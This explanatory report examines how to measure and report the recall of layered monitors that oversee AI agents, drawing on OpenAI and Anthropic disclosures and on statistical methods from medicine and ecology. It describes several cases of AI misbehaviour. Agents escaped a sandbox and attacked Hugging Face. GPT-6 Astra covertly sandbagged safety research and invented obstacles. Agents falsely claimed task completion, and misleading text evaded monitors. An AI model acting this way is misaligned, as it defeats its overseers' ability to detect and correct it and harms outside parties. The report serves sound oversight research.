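Each monitor's score was its recall multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly cleared. Random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Unlike precision, this score doesn't change with the proportion of positive cases in the test. But a developer can't work out a monitor's recall from the score alone, because a monitor with 90% recall that clears 90% of negative cases scores 0.81, and so does one with 99% recall that clears 82%.

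The monitor given only the agent's actions and answers had middling scores. The one given only the agent's reasoning did much better, and the one given everything did best. Reasoning can reveal intentions that are hard to infer from commands, such as a plan to give a wrong answer.

The benefit varied with the model and the task. Of the models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least informative reasoning, but its actions were relatively informative. The monitors also missed some cases where agents falsely reported completing a task after their tools had failed. Guan and colleagues suggest that such a simple lie probably doesn't require written reasoning, so the reasoning may contain no sign of it.

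A monitor that reads the whole record is still one layer, and its score doesn't show what two separate monitors would catch. It can connect a plan in the reasoning with a later command, which a monitor that reads only one of them could not do. But a misleading passage anywhere in the record can affect its verdict. Guan and colleagues found a few cases during training in which text in an agent's final response misled their monitors. A monitor reading only the reasoning would not have seen that text. The researchers left open to what extent monitors with different views miss different cases, and whether combining them would work better.

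The best view for a monitor can also change when the agent changes. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as saying that the decline also affects monitors with the full context, at most output lengths. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra sometimes evaded monitors given only its reasoning, but monitors given its actions were much harder to evade. A developer who had dropped the action monitor because of the earlier ranking would have lost the more dependable layer in these cases.

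### Applying the results to live traffic

The rates measured in a test depend on how often it includes attacks. Only 80 of the 6,560 cases in Zanolini's second run contained neither misleading text nor a falsified record, so the blocked-payment rates of 0.9% and 7.4% apply to a system under almost constant attack. If attackers targeted one correct payment in 1,000, the choice between those two rules would matter much less, and most blocked payments would probably come from ordinary errors.

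Opus approved none of the frauds in 320 attempts, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate was 1.2%. At that rate, an attacker who made 58 independent attempts against one monitor would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The interval applies only to attacks like the ones tested, and an attacker with more time or a better method might succeed more often.

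Tests can also miss combinations of monitors that fail together. When Zanolini tried 18 of the pilot's misleading texts on new payments, one misled nine monitors across three model families. None of the second run's own attacks had misled all nine together. The source rule would still have worked, because the three remaining monitors each read a different source, but a developer who had planned only for the known groups would have been unprepared.

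Zanolini designed the sources in the payment experiment to be independent. In a real company, the vendor record and the supplier's portal might both take account details from the same database, in which case they would count as one source. Many agent tasks have no second record. Zanolini didn't test code review or access requests, and expects the results to transfer less well to decisions that depend on judgement.

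Agents that misbehave unprompted may also act differently from those in these tests, and might leave different evidence. Yang and colleagues used misleading hints to produce many of their bad cases, and Guan and colleagues instructed agents to carry out some of the sabotage.

Even in tests, it can be hard to decide what counts as a bad case. In some of Guan and colleagues' sabotage tests, monitors flagged agents that had tried and failed to cause harm, but those attempts were originally labeled harmless. The researchers removed some of these cases because the labels made correct warnings look like false alarms. They didn't set the monitors to a fixed false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, so their results don't show how many alerts reviewers would receive.

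Live traffic is unlabeled. A developer can have people investigate cases where its monitors disagree, but a bad case that every monitor misses looks the same in the records as a harmless one.

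## What AI developers have published about their monitoring layers

Nobody knows how many bad cases live traffic contains, so developers measure recall on known cases, which are either incidents from their own records or synthetic attacks. When GovAI examined the subject in 2026, it knew of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published anything about offline monitoring, in which monitors examine an agent's actions after the agent takes them.

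### OpenAI's layers and recall figures

OpenAI numbers the automated layers of its internal system from 0 (the activation probes) to 3 (the automated investigation). People respond to what these layers escalate.

A news summary of OpenAI's October 2026 page gives two sets of recall figures for recorded incidents, one for three levels of escalation and one for three models used as the monitor. A reasonable guess at the size of the test is 93 incidents, the smallest number that would produce all of these percentages after rounding.

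| Setting | Recall | Catches, if there were 93 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| First escalation level | 79.6% | 74 |
| Second escalation level | 90.3% | 84 |
| Third escalation level | 91.4% | 85 |
| Weakest monitor model | 20.4% | 19 |
| Middle monitor model | 63.4% | 59 |
| Strongest monitor model | 79.6% | 74 |

The 79.6% figure is based on 93 incidents, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 87%. The second and third levels differ by only one incident, but the gap between the weakest and strongest models is far too large to be due to chance.

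The meaning of the escalation figures depends on how the levels work. If 91.4% is the share of incidents flagged at any level and 79.6% is the share flagged as most urgent, the system flagged 85 incidents but gave 11 of them a lower priority. If each level is an additional check, the later checks caught 11 of the 19 incidents that the first one missed. Either way, no level caught the remaining eight incidents.

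None of the six figures is a recall for the activation probes alone or for the people who respond to alerts, so an outsider can't tell whether the probes catch any incidents that the other layers miss, or how often a person dismisses a correct alert. The figures also don't show how many false alarms each setting produces. A monitor model that catches 74 incidents instead of 19 might also raise many more false alarms.

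The test set is also limited because an incident only gets into the records if somebody or something noticed it. Suppose OpenAI's agents had produced 1,000 bad cases and the records contained 93 of them. If the system caught 85 of the 93, its overall recall could be anywhere from 8.5%, if it missed all the unrecorded cases, to 99.2%, if it caught them all.

The bias could go in either direction. Incidents that an earlier version of the monitor found are probably easy for the current version, which would make recall look too high. But incidents that employees or outsiders reported after the monitors had missed them are probably harder than average, which would make recall look too low. Separate recall figures for incidents found by monitors and incidents found by people would show how much recall depends on how the incidents were found.

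OpenAI also tests the system on simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and carries out red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitors. Simulated attacks and red-teaming can include kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet recorded, but only if the testers think of them.

The monitors' recall also affects what OpenAI can conclude about its models. *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal deployment as one way the company measures alignment. If OpenAI's agents caused 100 incidents in a month, the weakest monitor in the table would report about 20 and the strongest about 80. Switching from the weakest to the strongest would make misbehaviour appear to quadruple even if the agents hadn't changed. A fall in reported incidents could mean that the agents are behaving better or that the monitor is missing more.

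### Anthropic's path from a flag to a person

Anthropic also uses several layers, but they work partly in parallel, so a bad case that one misses could still come to light through another. A risk report it published in early 2026 covers informal monitoring by staff in ordinary use, automatic offline monitoring of its coding agent Claude Code, monitoring of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), and security monitoring. It also covers ways for external users to report problems.

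The offline monitoring is itself a series of stages. According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. A second stage filters out false positives and passes on about 50, or one in 2,000, for researchers to read. In an earlier report, the figure was about 30 summaries a week.

Anthropic's published catch rates on synthetic attacks cover only the monitors, and the company acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated some stages of the pipeline. Outsiders therefore have a figure for only one factor in end-to-end recall.

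The missing factors could matter much more than the published one. The table shows how end-to-end recall would depend on the second stage if the monitors flagged 90% of attacks and the people reading the transcripts recognised 80% of the attacks they saw.

| Flagged attacks that the second stage keeps | All attacks that reach a person | All attacks that a person recognises |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.5% | 68.4% |
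| 50% | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 0.05% (random choice) | 0.045% | 0.036% |

The second stage is almost certainly much better than random choice, since its purpose is to find the most serious transcripts. But the task is difficult because the stage must discard 99.95% of the transcripts it receives, and a monitor has already flagged even the harmless ones as suspicious. As in the later stages of Viola and Jones's face detector, the remaining cases are the hardest to tell apart.

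Improving the first monitor would also raise end-to-end recall only slightly if the second stage were the bottleneck. With half of the flagged attacks surviving, raising the monitor's recall from 90% to 99% would increase end-to-end recall from 36% to 39.6%. Raising the survival rate from 50% to 90% instead would increase it to 64.8%.

Coverage is a further limit. According to the August report, its main monitor sees roughly half of the tokens from agent scaffolds at some point. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, and a scaffold is the software that lets a model work as an agent. The monitor reads both the model's input and its output. It might read most of a long session and still miss the part where the agent did something harmful.

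Anthropic acknowledges in the report that its monitoring doesn't cover all agentic use and that there are simple ways to disable it. The company describes these weaknesses only in an unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. This is sensible, because a future model could learn about the gaps from a public description, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the unmonitored activity is mostly routine or includes the work where sabotage would do the most damage.

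In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. It also described a model that was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and said that earlier versions of the model had, in rare cases, concealed what they were doing.

The figures in such reports also age quickly. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the August report covers events only up to 15 July 2026, and that a month now seems a long time. It also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review but had not done so.

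### GovAI's criticism

GovAI concluded that outsiders could not assess the overall effectiveness of either company's offline monitoring from what the companies had published. It also criticized Anthropic's monitoring because later filters can discard flagged attacks. The August figures make this criticism more pressing because they show how little of the flagged material reaches a person, but they don't answer it, since the number of transcripts people read is not enough to determine how many attacks the filters discarded.

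OpenAI reported that, in a different test, its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objected that this would mean little if employees noticed only obvious misbehaviour.

The number of employee reports matters too. If employees had flagged 20 transcripts and the monitor had caught all 20, the monitor could still miss up to about 14% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. This limit would apply only to the sort of misbehaviour that employees notice.

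OpenAI's October figures partly answer GovAI. They cover recorded incidents in general and put recall between 79.6% and 91.4%, whereas OpenAI had earlier reported matching every employee flag. Both the monitors and the cases had changed, so the lower figures don't mean that monitoring got worse. The new test was probably harder and more informative. The escalation levels also show that recall depends on what counts as a catch, but they don't show how many incidents a person recognised and acted on.

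Both companies still leave gaps in the chain from misbehaviour to response. GovAI therefore recommends publishing the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection.

OpenAI has published one figure on its response speed. *Managing frontier AI risk* states that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This helps once somebody has recognised the problem, but the figure excludes the time between the start of the misbehaviour and the order. If an investigation takes two days to reach a person, cutting the final step from 35 seconds to five would make no practical difference.

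### Coverage and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in cybersecurity evaluations broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had previously reported that its monitors covered more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but it did not run those monitors on the evaluations.

A technical report by OpenAI describes how the incident developed. The company was using the evaluations to measure how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet and from OpenAI's infrastructure, with certain safeguards turned off so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents began communicating through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to store and distribute software packages. They later exploited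 a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory to escape the sandbox and reach the internet.

Two models took part in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The research model was responsible for most of the activity. The attack was a by-product of the agents' search for answers to the evaluations they were trying to complete.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over several days. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a contractor from the safety research group Redwood Research.

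No monitor was running, but with so many agents involved, even a poor one would probably have raised an alert. A monitor that read every transcript but had only a 1% chance of flagging each of the 700 attacking agents would have flagged seven on average. If its misses were independent, the chance of missing all 700 would have been 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. The true chance would have been higher if the agents' transcripts had a lot in common, which is likely because they shared methods and a message board.

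OpenAI states in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is plausible, but it is a claim about component recall on one incident, made after OpenAI knew what had happened. The claim also doesn't cover false alarms, which could be a serious problem in this setting. An agent in a hacking evaluation is supposed to hack, so a monitor designed for ordinary coding work might flag nearly every session. A useful monitor would have to distinguish authorised attacks on the test software from unauthorised attacks on the systems around it.

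The need to measure a model's full capabilities explains why OpenAI turned off safeguards that make a model refuse or that block its actions. That need is a weaker reason for leaving out a monitor that only reads the transcripts afterwards, because such a monitor doesn't affect how the agents perform.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Its technical report dates the agents' unexpected communication to May, and says that in early July they compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the message board was rebuilt after a wipe. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, and that OpenAI missed several chances to discover the activity. The team's observation came around seven weeks before the attack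 became public. In terms of end-to-end recall, a person recognised something unusual, but the system failed at the last step because this did not lead to a response that prevented the attack.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible, and that OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited.

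OpenAI's reported coverage could have been accurate but misleading, because it was measured as a share of internal coding traffic only. If that traffic made up 95% of all agent activity and the rest was unmonitored, overall coverage would have been 94.9%, not 99.9%. The effect on recall could have been much larger, since agents are likely to hack in evaluations that reward it. If half of all bad cases occurred in unmonitored evaluations, a system with 91.4% recall elsewhere would catch 45.7% overall.

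The incident also shows why a developer has to define what counts as one case. OpenAI could record the attack as one incident, as about 700 misbehaving agents or as thousands of separate actions. If it counted agents, the cases from this attack would outnumber the roughly 93 incidents in the October test by more than seven to one, and recall would mostly measure how well the monitors recognised that attack. An attack by 700 agents would count the same as one agent's misuse of a password if OpenAI counted incidents instead.

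### Coverage gaps at Anthropic

Anthropic has had problems with coverage, including a case where several layers failed for the same reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off the blocking of dangerous biological content in contractors' conversations. The setting also turned off the logging of flagged conversations, so they never reached review.

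This is a common-cause failure like those that engineers allow for with the beta factor. One setting disabled both the filter and the review meant to find conversations that the filter should have blocked, so Anthropic had no second layer when the filter was off. A recall test of the filter would not have revealed the problem, because the filter could recognise dangerous content. Only a test that sent known bad cases through the contractors' own connection would have revealed it.

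Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human message from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of which came from Anthropic's own teams on the same infrastructure. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, someone with harmful intentions could probably have got a job with one of its contractors and gained this access.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on a second search, in which Anthropic looked for cases where its models had reached the open internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious software package after concluding that the consequences weren't real. The first stage of the search selected 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts (1.9%) for closer review. One incident occurred in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

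Reporting recall within fixed periods would show such delays. Suppose a system recognises 40% of bad cases within an hour, 70% within a week and 85% within a year. The 85% figure is useful for learning how models behave, but a quick response might have limited the harm only in the 40% of cases recognised within an hour.

### Covert underperformance in safety research

The failures at Hugging Face and in the contractors' conversations happened because monitoring was absent or switched off. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed. The company's GPT-6 Astra model was covertly underperforming on some safety research, and staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

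OpenAI tested this with matched coding tasks, describing the work as either safety research or capabilities research, meaning research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

This is difficult for any monitor that judges one session at a time. If Astra had performed equally well under both descriptions, it would have failed about 84 of every 100 safety items. It actually failed 90, so only about six of those failures are extra, and the others would probably have happened anyway. A monitor that flagged every failed item would catch all of the extra failures, but its precision would be around 7%.

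An invented obstacle can also look like an honest mistake. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the model could have solved the problem, which the transcript may not show. If it doesn't, adding a second monitor that reads the same transcript would help little, just as Zanolini's payment monitors failed together when they read the same falsified record. Comparing the model's performance on matched tasks, where the description changes but the work stays the same, adds a new source of evidence.

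However, OpenAI would need roughly 490 graded items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the 5% significance level, assuming the items were independent. A detected difference would show that the model was underperforming on average, but not which sessions were affected. The comparison is therefore good evidence for deciding whether to trust the model with safety research, but a poor way to raise alerts about individual cases.

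The case also supports GovAI's doubts about using employee reports to test monitors. GovAI was concerned that people might notice only obvious misbehaviour, which a monitor would catch too. Here, the monitors had agreed perfectly with past employee reports but mostly missed the next problem that employees found.

It isn't clear which behaviour a monitor should have flagged. The drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and some of the tasks were to teach models to evade monitors. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks. The problem was the concealment, so a monitor that flagged every refusal would have penalised the better response. OpenAI found that the performance gap grew during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, but did not find the exact cause.

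## Estimating missed cases in live traffic

Recall on live traffic depends on how many bad cases got past every layer, and normally nobody checks the cleared traffic. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI has acknowledged it can't yet confidently measure its monitors' miss rate on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests. A developer can still estimate the number of misses by checking a random sample of cleared traffic, planting bad cases, or comparing what two layers catch.

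### Verification bias

Screening tests in medicine have the same problem. Doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in people who test positive, so they learn about the test's false alarms but not about most of its misses. If they calculate recall from the confirmed cases alone, the result is too high. Medical researchers call this verification bias.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal for 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. The scan detects 50 of the 55 confirmed cancers, so its recall appears to be 91%.

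The usual correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed, scales up the biopsy results in each group to the whole group:

cancers with an abnormal scan = 100 × 50 ÷ 75 = 66.7

cancers with a normal scan = 400 × 5 ÷ 40 = 50

corrected recall = 66.7 ÷ (66.7 + 50) = 57%

A developer can use the same formula with flagged and cleared episodes in place of abnormal and normal scans, and investigations in place of biopsies. The formula assumes that, within each group, bad cases are no more likely to be investigated than harmless ones. Investigating only the cleared sessions that employees complained about would break this assumption and probably overestimate the number of misses, because people complain more when something has gone wrong.

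The corrected figure also depends heavily on a few cases. In the example, each cancer found in a patient with a normal scan counts as ten. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, corrected recall would have been 77%, and with none it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% after correction. The researchers had found no missed cases, and finding just one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

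When a flag from any parallel layer triggers a review, the cases that no layer flags are rarely checked. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) extended the correction to three prostate cancer tests, where a positive result on any one led to a biopsy. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had detected a lesion. The formula applies his result to the other 220, so it estimates either zero or 220 cancers among them. Day and colleagues repeat the standard advice to check a random share of the people who test negative.

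### Random samples of cleared traffic

OpenAI's internal system sends later layers 5% of what its first layer clears. If this 5% is a random sample, the bad cases that later layers find in it give a rough estimate of how many the first layer misses.

Suppose a developer's monitors clear one million episodes, and investigators check a random 50,000 of them and find two bad cases. The sample is one-twentieth of the cleared episodes, so the estimate is 40 missed cases. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only two cases, and its 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 144 missed cases. If the monitors caught 90 bad cases in the same period, estimated recall is 90 ÷ (90 + 40) = 69%, with an interval from 38% to 95%.

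If *n* random checks find no bad cases, the true share could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. With 50,000 checks, that limit is 60 missed cases in the million, so recall is at least 90 ÷ 150 = 60%. With only 500 checks, there could be as many as 6,000 missed cases, and recall could be as low as 1.5%.

A developer that published only the best estimate would report 100% recall after either clean sample. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that this rewards people for checking less, since a smaller sample is less likely to include a miss. Webber studied searches for legal documents, where recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds. In one example, a search had a true recall of 25%, but estimates from small samples averaged 31%. A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate from a small sample is, if the developer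 uses a method suited to small counts. The common method based on the bell curve often gives intervals that are too narrow.

Even 50,000 checks, a 5% sample, are too few to estimate recall from one week of traffic in the running example, where the monitor alone catches 90 of 100 bad cases. The sample would contain none of the ten missed cases in about 60% of weeks, giving an estimate of 100%, and exactly one in about 32% of weeks, giving 82%. No sample could give the true figure of 90%. Over a year, the samples would contain about 26 of 520 missed cases, narrowing the interval to 86% to 93%. But by then the developer would probably have changed its monitors or its agents, so the figure would describe a mixture of systems.

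*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises a related mistake in the marketing of legal search software. Vendors often advertise a "margin of error of ±2%", which only means they drew a random sample of about 2,400 documents. That margin applies to the share of relevant documents in the whole collection, not to recall. In the running example, a random sample of 2,400 episodes would contain no bad cases 79% of the time, so it would provide almost no information about recall.

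A developer can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 32 of the 40 missed cases are among the 100,000 cleared episodes that the monitor scored as most suspicious. Taking 20,000 of the 50,000 checks from that group, and the rest from the other 900,000 episodes, would make the estimate as precise as a simple random sample of 100,000. Taking 40,000 from the suspicious group would make it no more precise than a simple random sample of 50,000, because each bad case found elsewhere would then count as 90 in the estimate. It would also leave few checks for cases that an adversary had made look harmless.

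Sampling some conversations more heavily helps only if the signal used to choose them is fairly strong. OpenAI's alignment blog describes how a model can find misbehaviour from users' reactions, and conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain violations. Sampling those conversations more heavily would cut the number of checks needed by about 3% at best.

Random samples are weakest for very rare events. Anthropic's search for agents that had reached the internet is an example. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across this set while assembling material for METR and found a fourth incident in it.

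The wider scan of 481 million transcripts found all four incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but a search with 47% recall would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. The scan first looked for signs such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed only the transcripts that had them. If people had also read a random million of the remaining 472 million and found nothing, there could still have been up to about 1,400 incidents among them. Network logs would be a better check because they record connections whether or not the transcript shows them.

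### Planted and replayed cases

Planting bad cases avoids the need to search through harmless traffic. The developer adds cases it knows to be bad, runs the monitors and counts how many they flag. To estimate a recall of *r* to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, it needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *r* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *d*²

| True recall | Cases for ±5 points | Cases for ±2 points | Cases for ±1 point |
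|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 2,401 | 9,604 |
| 90% | 139 | 865 | 3,458 |

The vendors' sample of 2,400 does give a margin of two points here, because every planted case is bad. Each kind of case needs its own sample, so measuring recall on 40 kinds to within five points would take about 5,600 cases in total if recall were 90% on each. Showing that recall is above 99% takes 299 cases with no misses.

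The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose a developer writes 40 descriptions of misbehaviour and generates 25 cases from each. If the monitor's results on cases from the same description have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 cases give only as much information as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 24 × 0.5) ≈ 77 independent ones. Writing more descriptions would help more than generating more cases from each.

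Cases written from scratch can look quite unlike real work. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) describes a way to keep most of each case real. Apollo starts with transcripts of coding agents from production use and public datasets, then inserts failures from a library of more than 40 detailed descriptions. The descriptions are based on real incidents and on theoretical concerns such as scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

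The surrounding transcript is real, but the inserted failure may not fit it. A monitor might flag the case because of a sudden change of style or a command that makes no sense at that point. Real cases would not contain these clues, so measured recall would be too high. A real agent might also prepare for the misbehaviour many steps earlier or clean up afterwards, and the monitor would need to recognise a pattern that the inserted failure lacks.

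Insertion can fail too, leaving a transcript with nothing wrong in it. If 5% of the supposedly bad cases were harmless and a monitor with 90% recall correctly cleared them, its measured recall would be 85.5%. Some tasks avoid this problem because a program can check whether the agent completed a forbidden side task. For other tasks, Apollo Research has to use monitors to label the test cases. It makes labelling easier by telling the labelling monitor which attack the generator used, and by using much more computing power per label than a monitor in everyday use could.

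This reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. Suppose the labelling monitor confirms 900 of 1,000 inserted failures and rejects the 100 subtlest, even though they are real too. If the monitor under test catches 800 of the 900 and would have caught 20 of the other 100, its recall appears to be 89% when it is really 82%.

Developers can also replay past conversations, having a current model write new replies to them. The conversations are real, so the model has less reason to suspect a test. OpenAI calls this suspicion eval-awareness and considers it one of the problems with fixed tests. But old conversations may not resemble current ones. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that users had agreed to share, and had five of its models rewrite the last reply in each. It then graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the results with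 recent production data. The researchers thought the failures and their rates might differ from those in production, because they expected that people who share their chats use them for less sensitive purposes and that usage had changed over the years.

Planted cases show the monitors' recall for each kind of misbehaviour, but not how often each kind occurs in live traffic. To estimate that, divide the number of live catches of each kind by the recall measured for it. If the monitors caught two acts of sabotage in a week and their recall on planted sabotage is 18%, there were probably about 11 acts, nine of which they missed. But if they caught none, the estimate is zero, even though monitors with 18% recall would have about a 55% chance of missing all three if three had occurred.

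### Capture and recapture

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If half of the marked fish turn up again, the second catch probably contained about half of all the fish. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many cases of a disease two separate registers both missed. Applied to monitors, it uses the overlap between two layers' catches to estimate the total number of bad cases, with no need to search the cleared traffic:

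total = first layer's catches × second layer's catches ÷ cases both catch

For the filter and monitor in the running example, the formula gives 300 × 900 ÷ 290 = 931 bad cases. The layers catch 910 different cases between them, which implies that they miss 21 and that combined recall is 97.7%. The true figures are 1,000 bad cases, 90 missed and 91% combined recall.

The formula underestimates the total because it treats the filter's 300 catches as a fair sample of all bad cases. The monitor catches 290 of these, or 96.7%, and the formula applies that rate to the rest. But the filter mostly catches cases that are easy for the monitor too, and the monitor's recall on all bad cases is only 90%. A confidence interval doesn't reveal the error, because it allows for chance but not for correlated misses. The 95% interval for the total is about 915 to 947, well below the true total of 1,000.

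Disease registers have the same weakness. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to report severe cases. If such cases are more likely to appear in both registers, the method underestimates the total and makes the registers look more complete than they are.

The odds ratio measures how strongly one layer's verdict predicts the other's, so a developer can use it to show how much the estimate depends on the overlap. It is 1 when the layers are independent and higher when they tend to miss the same cases. The number of cases both layers miss is the odds ratio times the formula's 21.

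| Odds ratio | Cases both layers miss | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 21 | 97.7% |
| 2 | 42 | 95.6% |
| 4.3 (running example) | 90 | 91.0% |
| 10 | 210 | 81.2% |

The developer can't calculate the true odds ratio from the two layers' live catches, because that requires the number of cases that both miss. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study, cites a warning that nobody can test the independence assumption directly. The developer could measure the ratio on planted cases and apply it to live traffic, if the planted cases vary in difficulty as much as real ones.

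A third source helps because it shows how much the first two overlap on the cases it catches. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three for this reason. The sources should differ in how they find cases. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, which estimated how many deaths had gone unrecorded, found that two of its sources depended heavily on each other, so it merged them into one "official" source and compared that with church records. Two monitors built on the same language model should probably count as one source too, while user complaints or network logs could serve as another.

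Adding more sources doesn't help with a kind of case that none of them can catch. If the running example also included 500 acts of sabotage that neither layer could catch, the catches would still be 300, 900 and 290, and the formula would still give 931, but the true total would be 1,500 and combined recall would be 61%. When layers tend to miss the same cases, the estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* used a formula designed to give a lower bound, because doctors were less likely to test for and report milder cases of whooping cough.

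The method also requires both layers to examine the same traffic separately. If the monitor received only what the filter flagged, it would catch 290 of the filter's 300 cases and no others. The formula would give a total of 300 × 290 ÷ 290 = 300 bad cases and no misses, even though the filter had missed 700.

### Mistakes by the people or models who check

Each of these estimates depends on a human or automated reviewer recognising bad cases. In the random sample, investigators found two bad cases among 50,000 cleared episodes. If they recognise 80% of bad cases among both flagged and cleared episodes, they undercount both groups by the same proportion, and the recall estimate stays at 69%. But the bad cases that monitors clear are probably harder to recognise. If investigators recognise 80% of the flagged bad cases and only 40% of the cleared ones, the true numbers are about 112 caught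 and 100 missed, so recall is 53%.

The gap widens when people investigate the flagged episodes and a language model checks the cleared ones. This is tempting because 50,000 checks by people, at five minutes each, would take about 4,200 hours, or a week of full-time work for more than 100 people. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a medical test look more accurate than it is. To limit this bias, a developer could have people judge a smaller random sample of cleared episodes without seeing the model's verdicts, then compare their verdicts with the model's.

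A checking model's false alarms cause the opposite error. If the model wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless episodes, it will add about five false finds to the two real ones. Each find counts as 20 missed cases, so the estimate of missed cases rises from 40 to 140 and estimated recall falls from 69% to 39%. This is easy to correct because people need to recheck only the seven flagged episodes, but the recheck won't find the bad cases that the model cleared, which are among the other 49,993.

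Capture and recapture is also sensitive to reviewers' mistakes, because reviewers have to confirm each layer's catches before they can count the overlap. Cases that only one layer flagged are likely to be the less obvious ones. If reviewers wrongly dismissed half of those, leaving 5 for the filter alone and 305 for the monitor alone, the estimate of cases that both layers miss would fall from 21 to about 5, even though the layers had missed just as many.

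Checking more transcripts can't correct an error that comes from the transcripts themselves. Even a very large random sample of sessions like those in which GPT-6 Astra invented obstacles could give an estimate of zero missed cases.

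## What a report on a layered system should contain

A developer that has tested its layers on planted cases and sampled its cleared traffic will have dozens of figures, but outsiders see only what it publishes. There is no standard format for reporting these figures. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes best practices, validated methods and common terminology for monitoring deployed AI as still at an early stage. Several organisations have nevertheless proposed what developers should report or let outsiders check.

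### The main proposals

GovAI, which found the published figures too thin to judge either company's monitoring, recommends reporting:

- the share of model outputs that monitors examine in each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the delay between an attack and its detection.

GovAI also recommends making synthetic attacks similar to real ones, because the recall figures mean little otherwise. With the running example's layers in parallel, the developer would report that 91% of attacks reach review and that reviewers escalate 80% of those. Multiplying the two gives an end-to-end recall of 72.8%. The 91% is the combined figure for all the automated layers, so one of them could be weak without the report showing it. None of GovAI's recommendations covers false alarms.

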